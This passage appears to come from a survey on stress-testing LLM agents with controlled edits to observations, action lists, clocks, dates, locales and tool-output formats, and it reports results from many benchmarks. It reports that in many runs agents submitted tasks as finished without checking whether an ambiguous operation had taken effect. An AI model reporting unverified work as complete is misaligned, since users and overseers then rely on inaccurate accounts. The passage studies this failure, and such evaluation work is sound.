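Even the one fact Patrol uses is available from two sources. At every step, the agents receive an observation, which describes what is visible, and a list of the actions they may take. The list includes "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" only when that bowl is in that cabinet. A version of Patrol that reads the list and ignores the observation also solved all 134 games.

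Chen and Chen told the two versions apart by adding decoys to the list, so that it offered an action for taking the target at every place. The version that reads the list then solved 18.7% of games, while the version that reads observations still solved every one. In another test, each action that handled an object had a 30% chance of failing without changing anything. The observation-reading version fell to 33.6%, because it never checked whether its actions had worked. After Chen and Chen made it repeat any action that produced the reply "Nothing happens.", it again solved every game, taking fewer than two extra steps on average.

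### Measuring responsiveness

To test language models at single decisions, Chen and Chen saved 1,376 situations from games that the expert had solved. They edited each situation in one of four ways:

- They added the target to a place where the expert had found nothing and moved on.
- They removed the target from a place where the expert had taken it.
- They replaced the report of a successful action with "Nothing happens."
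- They showed a closed container as open and empty.

Each edit changes the correct next action. Chen and Chen applied each edit to the observation alone, to the action list alone, or to both. They kept the game's usual wording and alphabetical order, and gave any added object a number not already used in the situation so that an agent would not confuse the new bowl with one it had already handled. As described earlier, their control edits had almost no effect on one agent beyond chance.

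Responsiveness is the change in the probability of the relevant action A:

R = σ × [π(A | x′) − π(A | x)].

Here x is the original input, x′ is the edited one and π(A | x) is the probability that the agent chooses A. The sign σ is +1 if the edit should make A more likely and −1 if less likely. For example, if an agent tries to take a bowl with probability 0.05 when the cabinet is empty and 0.65 after the tester adds a bowl, R is 0.60. R is 0 if the agent ignores the edit, 1 if it follows the edit completely, and negative if the probability of A changes in the wrong direction. Chen and Chen estimated the probabilities from eight samples per input.

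A tester can compare the three versions of an edit to find out whether an agent relies more on the observation or the list. If the agent reads only observations, editing the observation alone should have the same effect as editing both, and editing the list alone should have none. GiGPO-7B, a Qwen2.5 model trained on ALFWorld with the reinforcement-learning method GiGPO, scored 0.50 with only the observation edited, 0.25 with only the list edited and 0.69 with both edited. GiGPO-1.5B, a smaller model trained with the same method, relied more on the list, scoring 0.24, 0.44 and 0.72 on the same three versions.

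Editing a fact in only the observation or only the action list also makes the agent's input contradict itself. If the observation mentions a bowl but the list offers no way to take it, the agent has good reason to follow the list, because only listed actions work. The score for editing both is therefore a fairer measure of whether the agent uses the fact. The separate scores show where it gets the fact from.

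### What GiGPO-7B used and missed

The next table gives the percentage of the 134 games that each of four trained agents solved. Each agent's name includes its training method and its model size in billions of parameters. A hint is a sentence in the request that gives the target's supposed location.

| Condition | GiGPO-7B | GiGPO-1.5B | GRPO-1.5B | PPO-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.8 | 79.1 | 60.5 | 50.7 |
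| Observations emptied | 74.6 | 52.2 | 18.7 | 25.4 |
| Decoys in the action list | 83.6 | 61.2 | 49.3 | 42.5 |
| Both of these | 23.9 | 25.4 | 6.7 | 9.7 |
| Some actions fail silently | 87.3 | 67.2 | 52.2 | 41.8 |
| True hint | 99.3 | 91.8 | 77.6 | 73.9 |
| False hint | 64.9 | 61.9 | 38.8 | 34.3 |

GiGPO-7B still solved about three quarters of the games when every observation was blank, because the action list gave it most of what it needed. When the list also contained decoys, the agent had little information about where the target was and solved only 23.9%. The agent therefore does use its environment, but its normal score doesn't show that it can solve most games without the observations.

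Reports of failure had almost no effect on GiGPO-7B. When Chen and Chen replaced the report of a successful action with "Nothing happens." and changed the list of available actions to match, its responsiveness was 0.03. Of the trained agents, only GRPO-1.5B scored above 0.1, at 0.30. In complete games with silent failures, GiGPO-7B repeated a failed action in 13 of 403 cases. It usually detected the failure later, when the next action it needed was unavailable, and took 7.4 extra steps per game. Its success rate fell by only 4.5 points, so checking only whether it reached the goal would have made a serious weakness look minor.

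A false hint lowered GiGPO-7B's success rate by 26.9 points. In every game, the agent went first to the place the hint named. That was reasonable, since an agent can't know a hint is false before checking it, and true hints raised the success rate. The agent's mistake was failing to recover within the 50-step limit after going to the wrong place.

The results come from small open models, all based on Qwen2.5 and tested on one benchmark, with one run per game. Chen and Chen also point out that the models may never have encountered decoys or silent failures during training. An agent that ignores "Nothing happens." might be unable to use such feedback, or might never have had a reason to learn what it means. They propose training another agent on the altered games to distinguish between these explanations.

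### One reply, two possible worlds

The agent may also have to look for the deciding fact. In another part of *AGIBenchmark*, an agent performs an operation such as booking a train, issuing a refund or creating a purchase order. The system replies that the request is "submitted", "pending" or "processing", and that the result is not yet confirmed. The operation took effect in only one of the two versions of the environment, but everything the agent has seen up to that point is identical in both.

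An agent that always repeats the operation creates a duplicate in the version where it took effect, while one that always carries on leaves the work undone in the version where it didn't. Each task provides a way to look up the true state, such as listing the traveler's bookings, so an agent that checks first can succeed in both.

Fifteen open models attempted 12 such tasks once in each version. After the unclear reply, they reached the goal in 67 of 180 runs when the operation had taken effect and in 14 of 180 when it had not. They had succeeded in 70 of 180 runs with an ordinary, clear reply, so a test of only the version where the operation took effect would have made the unclear reply seem almost harmless. At most 14 of the 180 model-task pairs can have succeeded in both versions.

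The unclear reply appeared in only 310 runs because some agents never attempted the operation. In 63 of these runs, the agent successfully looked up the relevant state before any successful retry, and in 12 it successfully retried first. In the remaining 235 it did neither, and in 214 of those it still submitted its work as finished. These 235 runs include 52 of the 67 successes that occurred when the operation had taken effect, but all 116 in which it had not taken effect failed.

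These counts don't prove that the agents misread the reply, because some may have tried to check and received an error. The developers divided the results by version and classified the follow-up actions only after collecting the data. Each model ran each task once per version, so any single result may be luck, although a difference of 67 to 14 across all models is hard to explain that way. The version in which nothing happened also requires a second operation, so a useful control would be a reply that plainly says the first attempt failed. The agent would then need to do the same extra work, but without the uncertainty.

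Stronger models do much better on a similar test. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on tasks such as charging customers and publishing announcements. A request timed out, and the hidden fact was again whether it had taken effect. The six frontier models created a duplicate in only 0.5% of runs where it had, and agents completed the task in 99% of cases where it had not. Model strength may not explain the whole difference from *AGIBenchmark*, because Li told the agents to make each action happen exactly once, and a timeout is a clearer warning than "processing".

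Li also checked that no unintended detail let the agents tell the two versions apart. Their first action after the timeout was the same in 87% of matched pairs, compared with 82% of pairs of independent runs of the same version. If some detail had revealed the answer early, the matched pairs should have differed more often than the repeated runs.

The same frontier models created duplicates in 56% of runs when the original request was still on its way. They checked, found nothing, and tried again, and then the original request took effect as well. When the agent checks, a delayed request looks exactly like one that never ran. Li proves that if an agent always completes the task by checking and retrying when the request never ran, it must create a duplicate when the request is delayed long enough. A one-fact test is therefore fair only if the agent can discover the fact before it has to act.

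Better tools can reduce this problem. Li gave every such operation an idempotency key, a label that lets the service recognize a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. Across four models tested with and without these keys, duplicates from delayed requests fell from 61% to 9%.

### When an edit looks unnatural

A failure on one of these tests shows what the agent would do in the altered case, even if the agent is following a habit that works well in ordinary use. A request marked "processing" often completes without further action, and a list of permitted actions normally contains no decoys, so critics can object that an agent is right to rely on what usually happens. To estimate how often the agent would fail in practice, the tester needs to know how common the altered case is.

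The objection is weaker when the new fact is as ordinary as the old one. Flight prices change often, and a colleague can easily have a dentist's appointment at two o'clock. Edits like these also tend to leave the number of steps unchanged, so a failure is less likely to reflect a harder task. Someone still has to check the result for accidental contradictions. In *AgentAbstain*, where a program generated the tasks, three people each reviewed 100 pairs and judged 94% to 98% of them well designed. A few pairs may therefore be faulty, but too few to explain most of the failures of the best model, which scored 59.5%.

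## Shifting dates and clocks

A deadline can pass without anyone editing a record. An agent that helped a user book a health check for 6 May should give different advice on 5 June, even though its notes still list the appointment. A tester can check for this by moving only the clock. To check whether an agent depends on particular dates, the tester moves the clock and every dated record by the same amount.

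### Two relations

In the notation from Bob's task, c is the date and time that the agent sees. A joint shift adds k days to c, to every date in the environment state and to every date written out in the request. If ψₖ adds k days to every date in a final state, the relation is

C(φₖ(x)) = ψₖ(C(x)).

Moving Bob's whole trip from 5 to 12 January, as described earlier, is a joint shift with k = 7.

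A clock-only shift adds k to c and changes nothing else. If a deadline D lies between the old time and the new one (c ≤ D < c + k), a different action becomes correct. If the clock stays on the same side of every deadline, the outcome should stay the same, so a small shift like this can serve as a control edit.

In *τ-bench* (2024), for example, an airline customer can cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking. After that, a customer with a basic economy ticket can cancel only with suitable travel insurance or if the airline canceled the flight. The cancellation tool doesn't enforce these rules, so the agent has to compare the times itself. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), the airline agent's policy text gives the current time as 15:00 EST on 15 May 2024.

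Suppose a customer without insurance booked such a ticket at 16:00 New York time on 14 May. The clock reads 15:00 on 15 May, so 23 hours seem to have passed, and the agent should cancel the ticket on request. If the tester moves the clock to 15:30, the agent should still cancel, but at 17:00 it should refuse. The time zone label complicates this test because New York uses daylight saving time in May. An agent that takes "15:00 EST" literally will convert it to 16:00 in New York and calculate that exactly 24 hours have passed.

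### A joint shift with real dates

Suppose an office task starts on Wednesday 4 March 2026. Adding 365 days would move the start to a Thursday and disrupt any weekly meeting, so the tester might add 364 days, which is exactly 52 weeks. Adding 28 years also preserves weekdays, because any 28 years within this century contain 10,227 days, which is exactly 1,461 weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Role in the task | 364 days later | 28 years later |
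|---|---|---|---|
| Wed 4 March | Today | Wed 3 March 2027 | Wed 4 March 2054 |
| Mon 9 March | Call at 09:00 in New York, 13:00 in London | Mon 8 March 2027, when 09:00 in New York is 14:00 in London | Mon 9 March 2054, with the same time difference if today's rules last |
| Mon 30 March | Working day in London | Mon 29 March 2027, Easter Monday | Mon 30 March 2054, Easter Monday |
| Tue 31 March | Last day of the month | Tue 30 March 2027, not the last day | Tue 31 March 2054, the last day |

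If the user wants to pay an invoice on the last day of the month, the correct date after the 364-day shift is 31 March 2027. The relation predicts 30 March, so a correct agent violates it. The call goes wrong because the United States moves its clocks forward on the second Sunday in March, which is 8 March in 2026 but 14 March in 2027. A one-week shift from 4 to 11 March 2026 also crosses the 2026 clock change.

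The 28-year shift preserves month ends and leap years, but it takes the task far beyond any model's training data. It can also break software that stores time as a 32-bit count of seconds, which runs out in January 2038. For a task that stays within 2026, a shift of eleven years in either direction works better. The years 2015 and 2037 have the same weekdays, month lengths and Easter date as 2026.

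A shift can also move a task to a date or time that is harder to handle. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tests models on such cases, including the hour that clocks skip in spring, when one minute after 1:59 is 3:00. It also covers the repeated hour in autumn, Kathmandu's offset of five hours and 45 minutes, the international date line, business days and numbered weeks. On 500 realistic questions, GPT-5-nano answered 73.2% correctly, while four small open models scored between 10.2% and 28.0%. Many of the open models' errors were in formatting, and an agent that can run code might do much better. If a shift has made the arithmetic harder, failure on the shifted task is weak evidence of dependence on dates.

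Hospital researchers already use joint shifts to protect patients' privacy. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* reports that its developers shifted each patient's dates by a random offset into the years 2100 to 2200. They preserved the intervals between events, the time of day, the weekday and the approximate season. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Caution should be taken when using electronic health record database*, warned that researchers can identify weekend admissions only if every offset is a whole number of weeks. The weekday preservation stated in the database's description addresses that concern.

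Wang, Wu and colleagues also noted that the shifted dates are consistent only within one patient's records. Two people who shared a ward on the same day may now appear decades apart, which changes the count of patients there that day. A tester therefore needs to shift all dates in the environment by the same offset.

### Where dates hide

If the tester misses a date, a joint shift becomes partly a clock-only shift. Suppose everything moves forward by 364 days except a login token. The token has now expired, and the agent fails before it reaches the task. The tester has to check all of these places:

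- the system clock, any current time in the agent's instructions, and database functions that return the current time
- file metadata, such as creation and modification times
- logs, message histories and version-control records
- login tokens, security certificates and discount codes, which expire
- identifiers that contain a date, such as INV-2026-03-014
- labels that a browser calculates, such as "posted 5 minutes ago"
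- text inside emails, contracts and scanned receipts
- holiday tables and daylight saving rules, which the tester can't simply shift
- dates written into the goal check

A text search for "2026" finds some unshifted dates but misses any in a scanned image or stored as a count of seconds. *SentinelBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that monitor web pages, warns that browsers use the clock to verify certificates and pace page updates. Its developers would have to connect every component to a common clock to speed up simulated time.

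A movable clock is easier to design into an environment from the start. In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of construction-finance tasks, the tester supplies the time as an input and the programs never read the computer's own clock. Record IDs are based on the records' contents, not on when the program created them. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2025) introduced a hospital-records benchmark that sets the current time to 23:59 on 31 December 2100 and forbids agents from using the database's own "now".

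### Conversations resumed after a gap

*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reported a test that changed only the clock. In each conversation, a user had booked an event such as a health check, a visa interview or a thesis defense. The agent's notes contained the appointment, instructions for preparing, an unrelated invitation and the user's plan to rest tonight and continue preparing tomorrow. The user then returned and asked how to spend the evening.

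The notes and the question stayed the same while the clock moved from before the event to 30 or 120 days after it. Before the event, the agent should help the user prepare. Afterward, it should treat the date as past without assuming that the user attended, because nothing in the notes shows this.

The researchers collected 940 responses from five models. In 40 matched pairs, the agent checked the clock both one day before the event and 30 days after it. The agent correctly treated the event as upcoming in all 40 earlier responses, but it still treated the event as upcoming in 17 of the later ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made this mistake in 10 of 11 pairs, and its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in none of nine.

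Four of the models, including both DeepSeek models, answered at least 69 of 70 direct questions about dates correctly, so the errors didn't come from an inability to compare dates. Su and colleagues also examined 346 responses that were given after the event and had readable reasoning. In 342 of them, the reasoning included the fact that the date had passed, yet 116 of these still advised the user as if the event were still to come. In one case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's reasoning stated that 6 May had passed, but its answer told the user to copy down the details for 6 May and try again tomorrow. Two models produced 111 of the 116 contradictions.

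The researchers then gave the agents more information about the date. The table compares responses to the same tasks with and without it.

| Information added | Matched pairs | Treated as upcoming without it | Treated as upcoming with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current date in the request | 118 | 71 | 28 |
| Clock reading supplied before the reply | 124 | 73 | 32 |
| Current date, event date and whether the event date has passed | 123 | 73 | 0 |

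Su and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is working out the relation between the two dates. The reasoning records suggest a different explanation, because the models had nearly always worked out that relation already. The models may give more weight to a fact in their input than to the same fact in their own reasoning.

Stating the relation solved only part of the problem. In 102 of 189 responses to the version that stated it, the agent used wording associated with a completed event, although the notes left the outcome open. The word list also catches hedged phrases, so this count may overstate the error. A tester who looks only for outdated preparation advice would miss this error.

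A longer gap didn't help either. When the agents received the clock reading in advance, 18 of 93 responses treated the event as upcoming after 30 days, and 30 of 93 did so after 120 days.

All the conversations were synthetic and in Chinese, and language models did the grading. A second grading model agreed with the first about whether the agent treated the event as upcoming in 366 of 379 responses, but that result changed between runs of the same task in 13 of 48 cases. The study also graded advice rather than changes to an environment. Asking the agent to update the user's calendar or reminders could let a goal check test the same ability.

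### Whether agents look again

An agent that notices the time may still have to decide whether an earlier tool result is recent enough to use. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tests this with TicToc, a set of 1,864 conversations across 76 scenarios. Some scenarios involve information that rarely changes, such as regulations, and others involve stock prices or live auctions. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling a tool again.

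Every conversation has three versions, which differ only in the gap before the last message. At least five people judged whether the agent should call a tool in each version. The researchers kept the 3,016 of 5,592 samples on which the judges clearly agreed, then scored each model with

score = ½ × (share of needed calls made + share of unneeded calls avoided).

An agent that always calls a tool scores 50%, because it makes every needed call but also every unneeded one. An agent that never calls a tool also scores 50%.

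The best of 18 models scored just above 55% without time stamps, and none scored above 65% with a time stamp on every message. Most models called tools more often when they had time stamps, whether or not people wanted a new call. They also called tools more often in longer conversations, perhaps because they used the number of messages to judge how old the information was.

Written reasoning hardly helped the Qwen3 models. Fewer than 4% of their reasoning traces mentioned a time stamp. In the resumed conversations, by contrast, models usually noted the date but then failed to act on it. One reason may be that TicToc's questions don't draw attention to time, whereas the phrase "this evening" does.

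A general reminder that time had passed had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably but did little for most other models. Cheng and colleagues trained several small open models to prefer the choices people had made, and the models' scores rose sharply on scenarios left out of training. Newer models have since replaced all of those in the study.

TicToc measures agreement with people's judgment, and its conversations aren't connected to a live environment, so it can't show whether the earlier information had become wrong. In a working environment, the tester could change a price during the gap and check whether the agent uses the new one. The tester should also score repeated lookups, which have little downside, separately from repeated bookings or payments.

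### Dates that should not matter

Chat software often inserts today's date into the text that a model reads before the user's message. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) gave six models the same questions on general knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and programming, and changed only this date. None of the correct answers depended on the date. When the date changed from one to another within 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. Most of these switches canceled out, so a typical score moved by only 2.3 percentage points.

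Reruns with the same date gave identical answers, so the date caused the differences. But moving the date by one day changed 4.3% of results, about as many as changed when the computer processed a different number of questions at once (4.2%). The models were probably reacting to a small change in their input rather than reasoning about time.

None of the eleven evaluation programs that Zahran and colleagues examined fixes the date by default. A source run on Monday and a follow-up run on Tuesday may therefore differ by an unintended edit to the date. To avoid this, the tester can set the date explicitly and record it with the results.

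*Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with each date in 2024. The gap between a model's best and worst dates reached 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on mathematics. Two dates chosen at random would usually differ much less, because these gaps compare the extremes of a whole year. No date was consistently better. On any given date, two models' scores moved in the same direction about half the time, as chance would predict.

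These experiments used single questions. A small difference could grow over the many steps of an agent's run, so a clock test should run its control edit on the full task.

### Dates after the training cutoff

Very few published studies directly test joint shifts on agents or compare the same agent task before and after a model's training cutoff. The closest experiments each lack part of the comparison.

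*SPAN* (Miao, Fu and Wei, 2025) tested models on converting dates between calendars, using the same question templates while setting "today" to 1 July of every fifth year from 1960 to 2060. Six models averaged 34.5%, and their accuracy dropped sharply for future dates. An agent that wrote code and used a conversion tool averaged 95.31% and was consistently accurate across the century. The drop therefore seems to reflect weak recall of future conversions rather than a general inability to work with future dates. The test also isn't a clean joint shift, because the other calendars don't stay aligned with the Gregorian calendar from year to year.

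Lee and colleagues' hospital benchmark is set in the year 2100. OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded in 81.3% of attempts at the 286 tasks where the user added conditions to a request step by step. A distant date therefore doesn't prevent an agent from working, but the benchmark has no version with ordinary dates, so nobody can tell whether the shift lowered the score. *BlindToChange* (2026) doesn't shift the dates of existing facts, but uses real events from after every tested model's reported cutoff to test whether agents look for new facts.

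Agents may have trouble with later dates. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimates a model's implied present from the verb tenses it associates with different years. Across 13 models, the implied present was on average within 0.85 years of the training cutoff. An agent might therefore treat a record from 2037 as a future plan, even when its clock is set to 2038.

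Unusual dates can also trigger refusals. Zahran and colleagues searched for the most disruptive dates in any year and found a date in the year 3846 that lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on general knowledge by 36.5 percentage points. The model's output often included an objection that the date didn't fit its stated knowledge cutoff of December 2023. When the researchers fixed the day at 14 July and varied the year from 1 to 9999, the model's score on that test never fell by more than 5.2 points, so distance from the cutoff was not enough to cause the larger drop. The four models from outside the Llama family had no significant losses.

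A tester could separate the effect of a future date from the effect of shifting the date at all by running one 2026 task in 2015, 2026 and 2037. The weekdays and month ends are the same in all three years. If an agent fails only in 2037, the later date is a plausible cause. If it fails in both 2015 and 2037, the tester should first look for a record that the shift missed or an expired certificate. The task also has to avoid companies and products that didn't exist in 2015, since an agent could reasonably question those.

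## Changing locale, units and formats

A tester can also keep a date the same and change only its format. An appointment on 3 April 2026 is dated 03/04/2026 on a computer set to British English and 04/03/2026 on one set to American English. A locale is a set of such conventions for dates, numbers, units and language.

### What stays the same

Some locale changes leave every fact alone, while others alter the facts that decide the answer.

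| Change | Example | Effect on the correct outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Notation | 3.5 becomes 3,5 | None, once each number is read by its own convention |
| Exact conversion | 5 miles becomes 8.04672 km | None, once the units match |
| Conversion at a moving rate | A limit in dollars becomes one in euros | Depends on the rate and the day |
| Different rule | A price that includes tax becomes one that excludes it | May change |

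For the first two rows, let Nₐ be a program that reads a final state by the conventions of locale a and rewrites its quantities in a standard form. If the source run uses locale a and the follow-up run uses locale b, the relation is

N_b(S′_f) = Nₐ(S_f).

Each state needs its own parser, because one written for American dates would read 03/04/2026 as 4 March even when the state means 3 April. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) applies this idea to word problems and stores every quantity as an exact fraction so that conversion adds no rounding error.

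A tester can make a currency change exact by putting one exchange rate in the environment and using it in the goal check. Without a fixed rate, the agent and the check may use rates from different days. Tax rules take more work because British shops normally quote consumers prices with tax and American shops normally quote them without, so moving a shop abroad can change which of two offers is cheaper.

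*WorldBench* (2026) has separately written tasks for users in seven languages, with local currencies, documents and organizations. This suits a comparison of how well agents serve different users, but a difference in scores can't be traced to notation because the tasks differ in far more than notation.

### A date with two readings

Suppose a file contains the line "renewal due 03/04/2026", and the agent has to put the renewal in a calendar. The date means 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States. If the tester switches the computer from British to American settings and rewrites the date as 04/03/2026, the correct entry is still on 3 April.

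If the tester changes the locale settings but leaves a date written as 03/04 unchanged, the correct reading depends on who wrote it. An American reader would take it to mean 4 March, but in a British company's letter it still means 3 April. The environment has to make clear which convention applies. If it doesn't, a good agent should ask, and the relation no longer holds.

Only 132 dates a year (12 × 12 − 12) can expose an agent that reads the day and month in the wrong order, because the day must be 12 or lower and differ from the month. The agent will still get 25/04/2026 right, since there is no 25th month, and 05/05/2026 is the same day in either order.

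### Rounding near a limit

A user asks for a shop within 5 miles, and the nearest one is 4.98 miles away. A mile is exactly 1.609344 km, so the shop is 8.0145 km away and the limit is 8.0467 km. The shop qualifies in both units. But if the tester rounds the limit to 8.0 km, the shop is about 15 meters too far away, and an agent would be right to reject it. If the map also rounds the shop's distance to 8.0 km, the shop appears to qualify again.

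To find out which cases are at risk, let d be the distance, L the limit and k the conversion factor. Without rounding, d ≤ L and kd ≤ kL always give the same verdict. Suppose rounding moves the converted distance by at most h_d and the converted limit by at most h_L. Together these errors can close a gap no larger than their sum, so the verdict can change only if

k × |d − L| ≤ h_d + h_L.

Rounding to one decimal place moves a number by at most 0.05. If both numbers are rounded, the risky zone extends 0.1 km, or about 0.06 miles, on either side of the limit. The shop at 4.98 miles is inside this zone, while one at 4.9 miles is outside it.

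The tester should work out the zone before running any agent, then exclude the cases inside it or score them separately. Choosing the tolerance afterward can make violations appear or disappear, as the steering tests in *DeepTest* showed. The tolerance for recorded values should also be set in advance. If the agent must record the shop's distance in kilometers, a tolerance of 0.05 km accepts 8.0 and 8.01 but rejects an unconverted 4.98.

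Separate scoring has an advantage over exclusion because close comparisons can be hard for models even without rounding. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) had models compare quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m, and accuracy fell when the two were nearly equal. They conclude that models rely partly on separate cues from the number and the unit, rather than simply converting both quantities to one scale.

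### Reading, passing on and writing back

Suppose a German invoice totals "1.250 €", which means one thousand two hundred and fifty euros. The agent has to pay it through a tool that uses a point as the decimal mark, then enter the amount in a German spreadsheet, which uses a comma. The table gives the values the two systems store, written with a decimal point.

| What the agent does | Amount paid | Amount in the spreadsheet |
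|---|---|---|
| Handles every step correctly | 1250 | 1250 |
| Reads the total as one euro and 25 cents | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Reads it correctly but sends "1.250" to the tool | 1.25 | 1250 |
| Pays correctly but types "1,250" in the spreadsheet | 1250 | 1.25 |

The tester can't tell from the payment alone whether the agent misread the total or formatted the tool call badly, but the spreadsheet shows which happened. If a task leaves only one record, the tester has to read the text of the call. Either mistake is large, because mishandling the separator in 123.456 makes a quantity wrong by three orders of magnitude (Kaye, 2026, *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*).

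The evidence on units and number notation comes mainly from question answering. Atta-Duncan gave five open models 3,600 word problems and rewrote the quantities as fractions, percentages, number words, scientific notation or smaller units. On the unit problems, Mistral Small 4's accuracy fell from 98.0% to 69.9%, while the other systems scored at least 97.1%. Of Mistral's 301 wrong answers, 265 were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. When asked for the total length in meters of 11 boards, each 330 centimeters long, it answered 3630 meters instead of 36.3. The model multiplied correctly but attached the wrong unit, so a format check would have accepted the answer.

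Such an error can also go uncorrected in later steps. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted wrong unit conversions into models' written reasoning. GPT-4o mini accepted one and based its final answer on it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was largely unaffected.

To convert between currencies, a model also needs to know the exchange rate. *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (2025) reports that seven open models answered questions about fiscal data with an average accuracy of 62.5% in US dollars, 53.1% in euros and 46.8% in pounds. The models may have known the amounts in dollars but not the exchange rates, so the drop isn't clear evidence that they had trouble with notation.

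Tool calls can fail because of language as well as number format. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) defines "argument language mismatch" as choosing the right tool and argument but giving the value in the wrong language. Its test expects values in the user's language. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026), by contrast, describes an agent copying the user's words into a tool that accepts only English values. A Spanish speaker's "Londres" could therefore be right for one tool and wrong for another, so the tester has to establish which language the tool expects before counting a failure. In *Arabic Prompts with English Tools* (2026), switching the user's request from English to Arabic lowered tool-calling accuracy by 5% to 10% on average. Translating the tool descriptions as well made the results worse.

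Responding in a different language may be harder for models than reading instructions or content in one. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) varied the languages of the instruction, the content and the response separately. Twenty models averaged 0.829 when all three matched, 0.795 when only the instruction differed, 0.746 when only the content differed and 0.694 when only the response differed.

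The goal check can make the same mistakes as an agent. Atta-Duncan's first program for reading answers accepted "1.494e4" but not "1.494 × 10⁴", and it scored the five systems at 0.5% to 34.7% on the scientific-notation problems. After a correction, they scored 88.6% to 99.6%. The scoring program in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) read the Greek number 114.200 as 114.2 and turned 3,5 into 35. It marked five correct answers wrong, out of six that used Greek thousands notation. That affected only 5 of 1,100 results, but in a test built around number formats it could affect nearly every follow-up run.

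### Agents working in other languages

Agent studies have mostly changed the language and left numbers unchanged. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) adapts the customer-service tasks of τ²-Bench to Vietnamese, Indonesian, Thai, Filipino and Mandarin. A program maps translated values back to the English ones before each tool call and before scoring, so the tools and the goal check can stay the same.

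| What appears in the other language | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% |
| The conversation | 61% |
| The tool descriptions | 55% |
| The conversation, tool descriptions, policies and database text | 51% |

The third figure covers two agents and the others cover three, so the drop from 61% to 55% may partly reflect the choice of agents. In 19% of the translated order items that Nguyen and colleagues checked, the product's name didn't match its name in the catalog. They corrected this only in a later release, after the experiments. Qwen3-235B's success rate on the retail tasks fell from 59% to 25% when everything was translated, and mismatched names may account for some of that drop.

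In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of the performance gap between languages comes from the test itself. They machine-translated tasks on a simulated phone into ten languages, leaving identifiers and timestamps unchanged. Seven agents had three attempts at each task, and the share they solved at least once fell by 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7's share fell from 82.7% to 73.6%.

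A language model then examined Claude's failures, comparing them with successful English runs where these existed. Caciolai and colleagues used its verdicts to attribute 55% of Claude's gap to the agent, 35% to the translation and 10% to the goal check. Five people reviewed 140 of the verdicts and agreed with 128.

Some translations had changed the task. One request concerned events "whose titles begin with 'Research'", and the Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions used a word for job titles, so the agent found no events. Another asked the agent to delete "my contact from the US" when the user had two. In English, the singular "contact" conflicts with there being two matches, and the agent asked which one the user meant. Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian don't require nouns to be marked as singular or plural, and in those versions the agent deleted both contacts. A tester who translates a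 request has to preserve such clues or change the expected outcome.

The gap came mostly from the wrong number of actions and from rejected text. For the three agents that Caciolai and colleagues examined in detail, failures on numeric checks changed by at most 0.33 points. This is weak evidence about locale formats because the study did not vary them systematically.

Better adaptation can close much of the performance gap between languages. Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026), in *GAIA-v2-LILT*, adapted an agent benchmark to five languages and checked that each question still matched its answer and made sense in its new setting. Success rates rose by up to 32.7% over minimally translated versions, and the best case came within 3.1% of English. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, likewise found that localization had made some tasks unsolvable, and repaired them by, for example, adding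 missing information.

Changing the language of a desktop also changes what appears on the screen. *macOSWorld* (Yang, Ci and Shou, 2025) switched both the request and the operating system between five languages. Over 171 tasks, the average success rates of six agents were 19.3% in English, 17.7% in Russian, 17.2% in Chinese, 15.8% in Japanese and 13.7% in Arabic. Anthropic's agent fell from 44.4% in English to 31.6% in Arabic. OpenAI's agent fell from 33.3% to 28.1%, but did better in Russian (39.2%) than in English. Newer agents have since replaced all six.

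Switching to Arabic also mirrors the screen, and Anthropic's agent sometimes clicked where a control would have been in a left-to-right layout. The Arabic result therefore mixes the effects of language and layout. *MPR-GUI* (2025) avoids much of this problem by using closely matched screens in six languages. It still reports a gap between English and the other languages, particularly on questions that require more reasoning.

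### The format of tool output

A tool can return the same record as JSON, YAML or Markdown. In *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (2026), agents that read data from files averaged 75.4% with YAML, 74.9% with Markdown and 72.3% with JSON, differences that were not statistically significant. But Llama 4 Scout scored 72% with Markdown and 59% with JSON, while GPT-5.2's scores varied by less than two points between formats.

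Format matters much more for base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions or use tools. On 100 coding tasks in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026), the base version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B succeeded in 4.3% of attempts with JSON and 33.0% with a mixture of Markdown and XML. But the model also had to write its actions in the format being tested. A test of tool output alone would change only the format of what the agent reads and keep the format of its calls fixed.

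### Dates in other calendars

Changing the calendar is also a conversion, but it depends on tables and rules instead of a single factor. *SPAN*, the calendar benchmark described earlier, tests conversions between the Gregorian calendar and the Chinese lunar, Hebrew, Islamic, Persian and Shaka (Indian national) calendars. In Miao and colleagues' results, all six models did better converting from the Gregorian calendar than into it, by 4.0 to 17.5 percentage points.

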